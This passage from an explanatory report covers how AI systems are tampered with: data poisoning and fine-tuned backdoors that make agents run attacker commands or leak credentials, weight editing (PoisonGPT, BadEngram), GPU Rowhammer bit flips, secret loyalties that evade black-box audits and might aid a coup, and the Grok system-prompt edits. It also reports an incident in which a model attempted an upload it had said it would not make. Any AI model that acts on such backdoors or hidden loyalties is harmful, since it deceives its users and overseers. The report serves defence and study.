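In an experiment that needed less computing power, the researchers varied the percentage of poisoned examples directly. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training on data in which between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, whatever their percentage.

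They found the same when they poisoned post-training data for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This backdoor is much more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but it requires access to the post-training data, which someone who only publishes a web page doesn't have.

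The 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach one simple behaviour to models of up to 13 billion weights. The leading commercial models are far larger. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about one in 24 million, and the study doesn't show whether they would still be enough. The researchers also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, so the result doesn't account for the difficulty of getting them past a developer's filters.

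The most important open question was whether the backdoors would survive further training. The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining and didn't put those models through the post-training that a commercial model receives. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues called the earlier evidence on survival inconclusive.

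### More harmful behaviour and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a much more harmful behaviour survives post-training. They wanted an AI agent working on a user's computer to run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. Such a command could give the attacker control of the machine. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three clean stages of post-training: examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that a program can mark.

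The largest model had 4 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in the victim's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

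These percentages need some care, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 would correspond to a chance of about 8% per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 0.08

Prompts differ in practice, which can only make the true average higher, so 8% is a minimum. For the rare string, the minimum is about 0.35%. An attacker whose victims use the agent every day gets many attempts, so counting 32 at a time isn't unreasonable, but a reader who mistook 92.7% for the chance that a single request goes wrong could be badly misled.

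The experiment also does not show that a handful of documents can produce this behaviour, since a share of 0.1% meant 500,000 poisoned documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker relying on web comments would have to try some 385 million pages to insert them all. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, the trained agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. A similar amount of poison had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive later training.

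The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. At 0.1%, the run used for the comparison scored 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%, so chance affects the results considerably. The attack still worked occasionally at the lowest level, and the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the naturally occurring trigger, the success rate after all the training was 13.1% for the model with 600 million weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. All three learned from the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of model size alone. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model with more than 4 billion weights.

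Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a planted belief. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured brand. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model preferred that brand 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training on examples of good answers reduced this difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

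Larger models therefore kept more of the backdoor but less of the belief. One explanation is that a belief about cars can affect ordinary conversations, so ordinary post-training has a chance to correct it, whereas clean training data rarely or never contain a backdoor's trigger. The studies also used different training recipes, and their model sizes barely overlap. The way the documents are written matters too. When Hu and colleagues tried another style of poisoned document with the same naturally occurring trigger, the largest model's success rate was only 3.2%. Neither study is a sound basis for predicting what a model a hundred times larger would do.

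*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changed with the size of the model and with how far its training had progressed. Its experiments set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, so they don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues' finding about the number of documents. But they give another reason not to assume that 250 documents is a constant that holds for every model.

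Poisoning barely changes a model's scores on ordinary tests, so the owner can't rely on them to detect it. On a set of general benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Post-training did not produce a difference that would have revealed the backdoor either. They conclude that developers should control where their data come from, and that businesses should also limit and check what an agent is allowed to do. Restricting the agent helps even when nobody knows that the model is poisoned, because the attacker's command still has to run.

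### Poisoned medical models

In January 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University on how false medical text in training data affects language models. They planted misinformation in the Pile, a popular public training set, and trained models on the altered data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a note from the US government's health care research agency, AHRQ, describes this as a danger to patient safety.

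In the best-known experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. They used a language model to write the 2,000 articles this required, at a cost of $5. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that harmful content in the trained model's answers rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the medical literature, specifies that the rise was in answers to adversarial prompts, which are questions intended to bring out harmful answers.

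A rise of 4.8% is far too small to justify Tangermann's headline, which says that such poisoning compromises "the whole thing". The figure is also hard to interpret without the clean model's rate of harmful answers. If that rate were 10%, a relative rise of 4.8% would bring it to about 10.5%, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 14.8%. Either could matter to a hospital whose patients ask thousands of questions, but the second would add ten times as many harmful answers.

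The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare medical models. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, says the most popular open benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning.

A medical benchmark covers all of medicine, so a few more wrong answers about vaccines barely change the total score, just as the gang's 20 payments barely changed the bank's catch rate. Many benchmarks are also multiple choice, so they don't test what the model would write to a worried parent.

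A hospital choosing a model may well rely on those scores. They can tell it which model knows more medicine, but not which has been poisoned. In terms of probability,

odds of poisoning after the test = odds before × (chance of this score if poisoned / chance of this score if clean)

If poisoned and clean models are equally likely to get the score, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A hospital that thought there was a 1% chance of poisoning before it saw an excellent score should still think so afterwards.

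The hospital could write its own questions about the subjects that matter most to its patients, but it might need a great many. Starting from the clean model's 10% rate of harmful answers, it would need about 740 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14.8% at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 60,000 to detect a rise to 10.5%. It would also need a clean version of the same model for comparison, which a buyer rarely has.

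*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that health systems test specifically for planted misinformation, compare answers with biomedical knowledge bases and put extra safeguards around high-risk subjects. A hospital doesn't need a clean model to check answers against an outside source. The New York team built a checker that breaks a model's answer into medical claims and looks for them in a database of established relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The share of false warnings would probably be higher in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer.

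A buyer can also ask the supplier where the training text came from, who could change it and how it was filtered. The answers won't prove that the model is free of tampering, but a supplier who can't answer gives the buyer reason to doubt it, even if the model scores well on benchmarks.

### The ByteDance intern

Training code is much harder for outsiders to reach than public text, but insiders work on it every day. It determines which examples the model learns from, how much the model is adjusted at each step and when training stops. A change to any of these can damage the model without altering the dataset. At the bank, changing a single rule could make the training program skip every fraud involving one merchant. The next model would then miss frauds involving that merchant, and a check of the stored labels would find nothing wrong.

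This kind of sabotage is also easy to mistake for an accident, since training runs often fail because of programming errors or faulty hardware. Engineers may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone suspects a colleague.

The best-known alleged case is at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company says that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Tian worked in the team that develops technology for ByteDance's commercial business, and the company dismissed him in August.

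The public learned of the sabotage only in October, when a report about a security failure spread on the messaging service WeChat. Online rumours said that it had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips on which companies train models, and had cost millions of dollars. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model, but called those figures exaggerated. The company said that its online services and other commercial projects were not affected.

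The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives the damage as $10 million, as though it were an established fact. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 8,000 processors cost $384,000 a day, so the intern would have had to waste the work of all 8,000 for about 26 days to cause that much damage. That is possible over two months, but it would be hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that the interference was confined to one team's project.

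Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, also mentions a rumour that the intern had used malware connected with Hugging Face. The rumour is weak evidence of how the tampering worked, and ByteDance's confirmation that it happened doesn't make the rest of the story true.

ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian became public in November. The company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company mentioned the suit in an internal disciplinary notice.

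The claim seems to conflict with the company's assurance a month earlier that its business was unharmed, though they could both be true if the money was for computing and staff time wasted on the research project itself. Neither statement comes from an independent source, and ByteDance had reason to understate the damage when reassuring the public and to overstate it when asking a court for compensation.

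The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had accepted the case, according to news coverage from November 2024. It is unclear whether the court has since given judgment or the two sides have settled, so the acts, the motive and the size of the loss remain ByteDance's allegations.

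## Changing the weights of a finished model

An attacker who poisons training data cannot be sure of the result, because filters, genuine examples or later training may undo the poisoning. Overwriting the weights of a finished model avoids these obstacles, because filtering and training are already over. The attacker can also test the altered model in private and adjust it until it works before replacing the original.

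The change takes effect as soon as the service loads the new file, and a search of the training data will find nothing wrong. However, it may not last as long as poisoned data. If the bank trains next month's fraud model from scratch, the edit disappears, whereas a false label stays in the dataset and affects every later version.

Few people at the bank can overwrite the weights of its fraud model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are much more exposed to tampering. An outsider can alter a copy and offer it to others, and the bank's staff may then install it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, point out that anyone can upload such a model to a public repository and claim that it is safe.

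### Further training

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more, for instance to teach it about their own products. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Whoever fine-tunes the model chooses all the examples, so they can teach it a backdoor along with the useful behaviour.

The security company ProjectDiscovery wanted to know how hard it is to hide a backdoor in a small open model. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, describes how the company's researchers altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The project cost less than $50 in all, and the final version took about two and a half hours.

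The researchers ran the model in Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a language model carry out programming tasks on a user's computer. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model had Codex fetch and run a program that sent the project's passwords and keys to the researchers. It did this in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the right ordinary action in all 50 tests without it.

A perfect score on 50 tests does not rule out a small error rate. A model that got 6% of ordinary tasks wrong would still score perfectly about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). But a business trying the model on its own work would probably not notice a difference that small either.

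The model had learned only the address of the harmful program. Whoever controls that address can change what the backdoor does, even months after the model has passed the buyer's tests.

ProjectDiscovery concludes that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. That is probably right about tests of the model's answers but too pessimistic about a company's other defences. The theft worked only because Codex could read the credentials and contact outside addresses, and a company can restrict both.

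Other researchers have planted backdoors as cheaply. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Her model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on a victim's machine. She found larger models easier to compromise, as Hu and colleagues did with backdoors planted in pretraining. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes altering five open models of different designs. Their hidden behaviour appears only when they work on the core code of the Linux operating system, so a Linux programmer would trigger it during ordinary work.

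A buyer who suspects a backdoor can't realistically find it by guessing the trigger. Even if he knew it was a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, he would have 2.5 billion pairs to try, which would take 79 years at one a second. Looking at the weights doesn't help much either. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, sshh12 plotted the difference between an ordinary coding model and a backdoored one, mainly to show that people can't interpret the plot.

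Researchers are working on better ways to detect backdoors. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described properties of backdoors that could be used to build a practical scanner. But in July, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said that nobody yet had tools to detect them reliably.

A model that behaves suspiciously may not have a backdoor. On 26 October 2026, the AI company Cohere published an incident involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer Alibaba model. Asked to write a detection rule, the model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba's cloud business, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that Cohere's sandbox, a closed-off test environment,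 blocked the connection. The security company Check Point replayed the same moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes reports that the destinations varied. An address planted in the weights would more likely have produced the same destination each time, so the variation is evidence against a backdoor, though it doesn't rule one out.

Many people install altered models by choice. An "abliterated" model is a copy that no longer refuses requests because somebody has edited its weights. A search for the word on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who downloads one is trusting a stranger's changes. The experiments show that adding a backdoor would take the stranger very little effort, but they don't show how many of these models contain one.

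### Targeted editing

An attacker who knows which weights matter can change only those. For example, a simple fraud model might have a weight for each merchant that it adds to the score of every payment to that merchant. An engineer who lowers the weight for a friend's shop lets fraudulent payments to that shop through without affecting any other shop.

Researchers have found that parts of a large language model work rather like a look-up table, in which a pattern in the text retrieves a stored association. They can change the model's output about one subject by changing that association, even though no weight is labelled with a merchant's name or a historical fact.

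In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, an edited copy of an open model called GPT-J. PoisonGPT said that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to set foot on the Moon, but it answered questions on other subjects much as before. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of GPT-J's publisher, EleutherAI. PoisonGPT had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could discover the error. But a buyer would have had to think to ask about it, and millions of other such errors are possible.

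A more recent attack adds a trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, studied a component that some new models have in addition to the main network: a large table of learned values. Short sequences of words in the text determine which values the model fetches from the table. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the text so far, then sets how strongly those values affect the rest of the calculation:

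contribution = gate × transformed value

The attacker changes the table, or the weights that transform its values and control the gate, so that a particular phrase brings up something harmful. The model learns all of these in training, so they count as weights, unlike the documents that a chatbot looks up.

The team first built a small model with 14.2 million weights that had to choose one of five tools for a task. After the attack, it chose the attacker's tool in 96.6% of tests with the trigger and 0.1% of tests without it. To check that the backdoor was in the memory component, they restored the original values during the test, and the success rate fell to 0.15%. When they instead fed the altered component's outputs into a clean model, the rate was again 96.6%, so the rest of the network had no part in the backdoor.

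They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in Cohere's incident, though the two events have no known connection. They changed 32.8 million of its 176 billion weights:

32,800,000 / 176,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00019, or 0.019%

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* attributes this figure to the small experiment, but it comes from the large one. The article also reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour.

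The altered Qwen model complied with 47.8% of 115 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse, when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it complied with 0.9%, or one request. The unaltered model had complied with 1.7%, or two requests, so a buyer who compared the two models' refusals without the trigger would have had no reason to prefer the original. A separately altered copy complied with 64.0% of 50 requests from a similar collection, AdvBench, when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent.

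The alteration was also hard to detect from ordinary performance. The altered copy answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A criminal who only wants harmful answers doesn't need this backdoor, since he can download an abliterated model and run it himself. The backdoor would be useful if somebody else ran the altered model and had connected it to something valuable. For example, if the bank built its chatbot on such a model, a customer who knew the trigger could get past refusals that protect other customers' records.

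The change affected only 0.019% of the weights, but that is more than twice as many weights as the small model contains. Altering even one weight changes a file's digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file, but the check has to cover the whole model. A check of the main network alone would have found nothing, whereas Fogel and colleagues' own program, which compared the complete file with a list signed by the publisher, rejected the altered copy. The program could not have detected changes that an insider made before the publisher signed the model.

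Further training and targeted editing overlap. Fogel and colleagues also used training to find the values they wanted, but confined it to one component.

### Flipped bits in memory

When a service starts, it copies the weights from a file into the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU. The memory stores each weight as bits, which it holds as tiny electrical charges. A program that repeatedly reads some rows of memory can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there changes value. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets the program alter data it has no permission to change.

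*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, the kind on which most businesses run AI models. The target was an NVIDIA A6000, a common workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. In the paper's scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on one GPU, as cloud customers may. The attacker has only ordinary user rights, and the GPU's error correction is off, which is the usual setting.

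The victim ran five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. A single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of one of them, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The average for the five fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. The models chose among 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign (*s*), five for the exponent (*e*) and ten for the fraction (*f*). For ordinary values, the weight equals

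(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

To store 0.5, the computer sets *s* to 0, *e* to 14 and *f* to 0, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the highest bit of *e* flips, *e* becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The flip adds 16 to *e*, which makes the weight 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as large. If the lowest bit of *f* flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005, a change too small to notice.

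One huge weight can ruin the whole model because each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the products. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and each product is about 0.1 or −0.1. They partly cancel out, so the total is typically around 3. If the weight that changed from 0.5 to 32,768 has an input of 0.2, its product rises from 0.1 to about 6,554. This is some 2,000 times the usual total, so the other 999 inputs hardly affect the result. The next layer uses that result in many of its own sums, where it again outweighs the other inputs. By the last layer, the answer may have almost nothing to do with the picture. Some results may also exceed 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and the computer then treats them as infinite.

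After such a flip, the bank's fraud model might give every payment the same score. If that score was below the threshold, the model would catch no fraud.

The attack depends partly on luck. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they searched, and tried four of them on the models. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit and ruined all five models. The other two changed the fraction and did almost no harm. The team found no flip that seriously damaged models with 32-bit weights, and no flips at all on two other types of GPU.

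The accuracy figures are also the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each targeting a different weight. But for one of the harmful bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. This fits an earlier simulation that the team cites, in which nearly half of all weights were vulnerable. If half are vulnerable, eight random attempts will all miss about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸).

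Lin and colleagues recommended turning on the GPU's error correction, which stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit. On their machine it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. By 2026, error correction was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier study. With so many flips, two sometimes fall so close together that error correction can detect but not repair them. With error correction on, this happened about once an hour on an A6000, and each time the GPU was unusable until somebody reset it.

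The same researchers also gained administrator rights despite the error correction. An attacker with those rights could replace the weights altogether. The researchers told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep their findings secret until 25 August. Error correction is still worth having, because it repairs the single flips that ruined the image models and turns most of the remaining flips into crashes, which a business will notice. But a business that needs to rely on its model should avoid sharing a GPU with strangers.

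### Comparing the three kinds of change

| Change | Access needed | How visible the damage is | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | A copy of the weights, and a way to install the altered version or persuade the owner to download it | Hidden in ordinary tests; a triggered action may appear in network records | Selective failure; leak if the model can reach secrets |
| Targeted editing | The same, plus knowledge of which weights to change | Hidden unless a test happens to cover the altered subject or contains the trigger; a fingerprint of the whole file reveals it, if the owner has the original to compare | Selective failure |
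| Flipped bits in memory | The right to run programs on the same GPU; no permission to use the model | Usually obvious from the accuracy, but the stored file is unchanged | Missed target or outage |

The attacker who needs the least permission therefore does the crudest damage. If flipped bits ruin the model, the bank's staff can reload its weights from the file, although checking the file won't show them what went wrong. With a backdoored model, they may go years without seeing poor results in a monthly report. There are exceptions to this pattern, as other researchers have planted backdoors by flipping bits in the memory of ordinary processors.

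### Secret loyalties

An insider at a major developer could alter a model that millions of people already use, whereas an outsider has to persuade somebody to install an altered one. Some researchers worry that an insider would give the model a secret loyalty to himself or his allies. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguish this from a standard backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed action. A secretly loyal model could favour its beneficiary in many situations, including ones the insider never foresaw.

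Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose work prompted the study, argue that secret loyalties could help a small group to stage a coup. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If governments give much of this work to AI systems, any refusal will depend on how those systems behave. A few people at one company might be able to control that behaviour for all of its customers at once. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on to its successors.

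Lamerton and Roger gave a loyalty to copies of an Alibaba model in three sizes, the largest with 32 billion weights, to test whether auditors would notice it. The altered models were meant to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. They did so in about 70% of such conversations. They also did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold those views, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

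The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. They tried each of five techniques 30 times on every model. They detected nothing when they did not know whom the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. An automated auditing program did no better. When the auditors knew the politician's name, which an outside auditor would rarely know at the start, their best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

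Checking the training examples worked better. A language model that read samples of the training data picked out harmful examples even when they were a small share of the total, although it made more mistakes as the share fell. This would help against an insider who adds examples to the company's own dataset, but not against one who trains a copy of the model on private data and then replaces the company's file with it, because the company would not see the private data.

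The study is good evidence that a narrow loyalty can stay hidden under questioning, but weak evidence that anyone could use one to take power. These models only had to give bad advice to people who were already extreme. A model that helped to stage a coup would have to act competently for its beneficiary over long periods without arousing suspicion. Other people would have more chances to notice as it acted in more situations. A less carefully trained version in the same study wrongly acted on its loyalty in about a fifth of the conversations that it should have ignored.

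A developer can also examine its own models more thoroughly than these auditors could. Lamerton and Roger describe earlier research in which teams that could study a model's internal workings recovered hidden objectives, while direct questioning failed every time. It is unknown whether such methods would find a loyalty that a skilled insider had designed to evade them.

Later training might remove a loyalty, but relying on this would be unwise. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors can survive such training, and in another experiment some of the training taught the model to hide the behaviour.

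Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about insiders who lead institutions. An engineer who wants to plant a loyalty has to get past the company's access controls, whereas a chief executive may be able to order the change and approve it himself. The controls would then stop him only if someone he cannot overrule also has to agree.

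## Changing the instructions and documents a running system uses

A chatbot's answers depend on the text it receives as well as on its weights, and the text is much easier to change. Anyone who can edit the system prompt, with or without permission, can change the chatbot's instructions by writing a sentence, without training data, a graphics processor or any knowledge of neural networks.

### Why an edit takes effect at once

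For every request, the service puts together the system prompt, any documents it has looked up and the conversation so far. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all of these:

P(next token | weights, system prompt, documents, conversation)

Editing a system's prompt or a document it uses changes the model's input, so the model's behaviour can change with the next question, without the training needed to change its weights. Changes to settings outside the model, such as the score at which a bank stops a payment, take effect just as quickly.

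Editing a system prompt takes less work than other ways of steering a model. To make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic's researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Anyone could get a cruder version of the same result by typing "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" into the system prompt.

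Companies often check such edits less carefully than they check code or weights. A prompt is ordinary prose, so product or marketing staff may edit it without involving an engineer. Editing the prompt is also a convenient way to make urgent repairs. Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude and found many passages he called "hotfixes", which Anthropic had added to deal with problems found after release. A company that relies on quick repairs has a reason to keep approval quick. Reviewers may also miss a harmful change because nobody can reliably predict how a model will apply a new sentence.

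### Grok in February and May 2025

The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It answers questions on Musk's social network X, where users often ask it to settle arguments. Musk calls it "maximally truth-seeking", so it is fair to judge it on accuracy.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had previously named Musk as a leading source of misinformation, and it now left out sources that said so. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction was live, but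 it lasted only a few days if it was introduced with Grok 3, which xAI had released that week.

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. Stricter permissions would not fix this failure, which is different from an employee avoiding review altogether.

Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" because users could read the prompts, and he did not treat the incident as a reason for new checks. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to reveal it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. By April, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the main sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025),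 The Decoder suspects that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way, which readers of the prompt could not have seen.

In the second, much more conspicuous incident, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began to discuss an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such an answer when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. The behaviour lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

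xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The wording that circulated came from Grok's own answers, and Platformer warns against trusting it because chatbots invent things. Golbeck told Cheddar that the replies were so alike that someone must have "hard-coded" them and made a mistake that caused them to appear too often. If Grok had brought up the claim only when users asked about South Africa, the edit might have lasted much longer.

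xAI explained that somebody had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not name the person. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

Some commentators doubted that an employee was to blame. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suggested that Musk was responsible, since he often promotes the claim of white genocide. The day before, Grok had contradicted a post he had shared about murdered white farmers. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. It matters who made the change because a rule that stops employees from editing the prompt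 on their own may not stop the owner.

xAI promised three measures: to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

### What caused the July 2025 episode

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jewish surnames. The first suspected cause was an instruction that xAI had added deliberately. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed the posts to that update. xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, the day of the worst posts.

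xAI later gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, it had updated some code that fed into the X bot, and the update brought old, discarded instructions back into use. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore produced more of the same. xAI said it had identified these lines through "ablations", experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

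The timing supports this account. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would mean it ended at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and NPR reports that Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon. If the weekend's instruction alone had caused the posts, similar ones should have been just as common on Monday. But that instruction was probably still in place when the old instructions returned, so it may have made the result worse.

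Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the published prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in Gruber (2025), found that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompts' published history. Its absence is consistent with xAI's account that a code update introduced old instructions. It also means that publishing the prompts, as xAI had promised in May, did not show the public every instruction Grok was receiving.

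Musk partly blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is a good objection to the idea that users simply tricked Grok but doesn't rule out the old instructions as the cause.

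Nothing xAI has said suggests that the July change was unauthorised. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that it was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. She said that nobody had altered the model's weights or training data. Most likely, staff with the right to update the code did so without realising what the update would bring back. The weekend's instruction was certainly xAI's own policy, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the company restored it on 15 July.

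In a letter of 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2025), members of both houses of Congress asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place. In a reply to a different group of lawmakers, Lim said that xAI had deleted the old instructions and added tests before release.

### Harmful changes that somebody approved

A rule that a second person must approve every prompt change could have stopped the May edit, if nobody could bypass the rule. It could also have stopped the February edit, if the reviewer had read the line. It would have helped less in July, because the dangerous sentences were already stored elsewhere and a reviewer looking at the code update might have seen nothing about Hitler or political correctness. To catch them, xAI would have had to read the complete text that reached the model, or test the updated bot on some hostile threads before releasing it.

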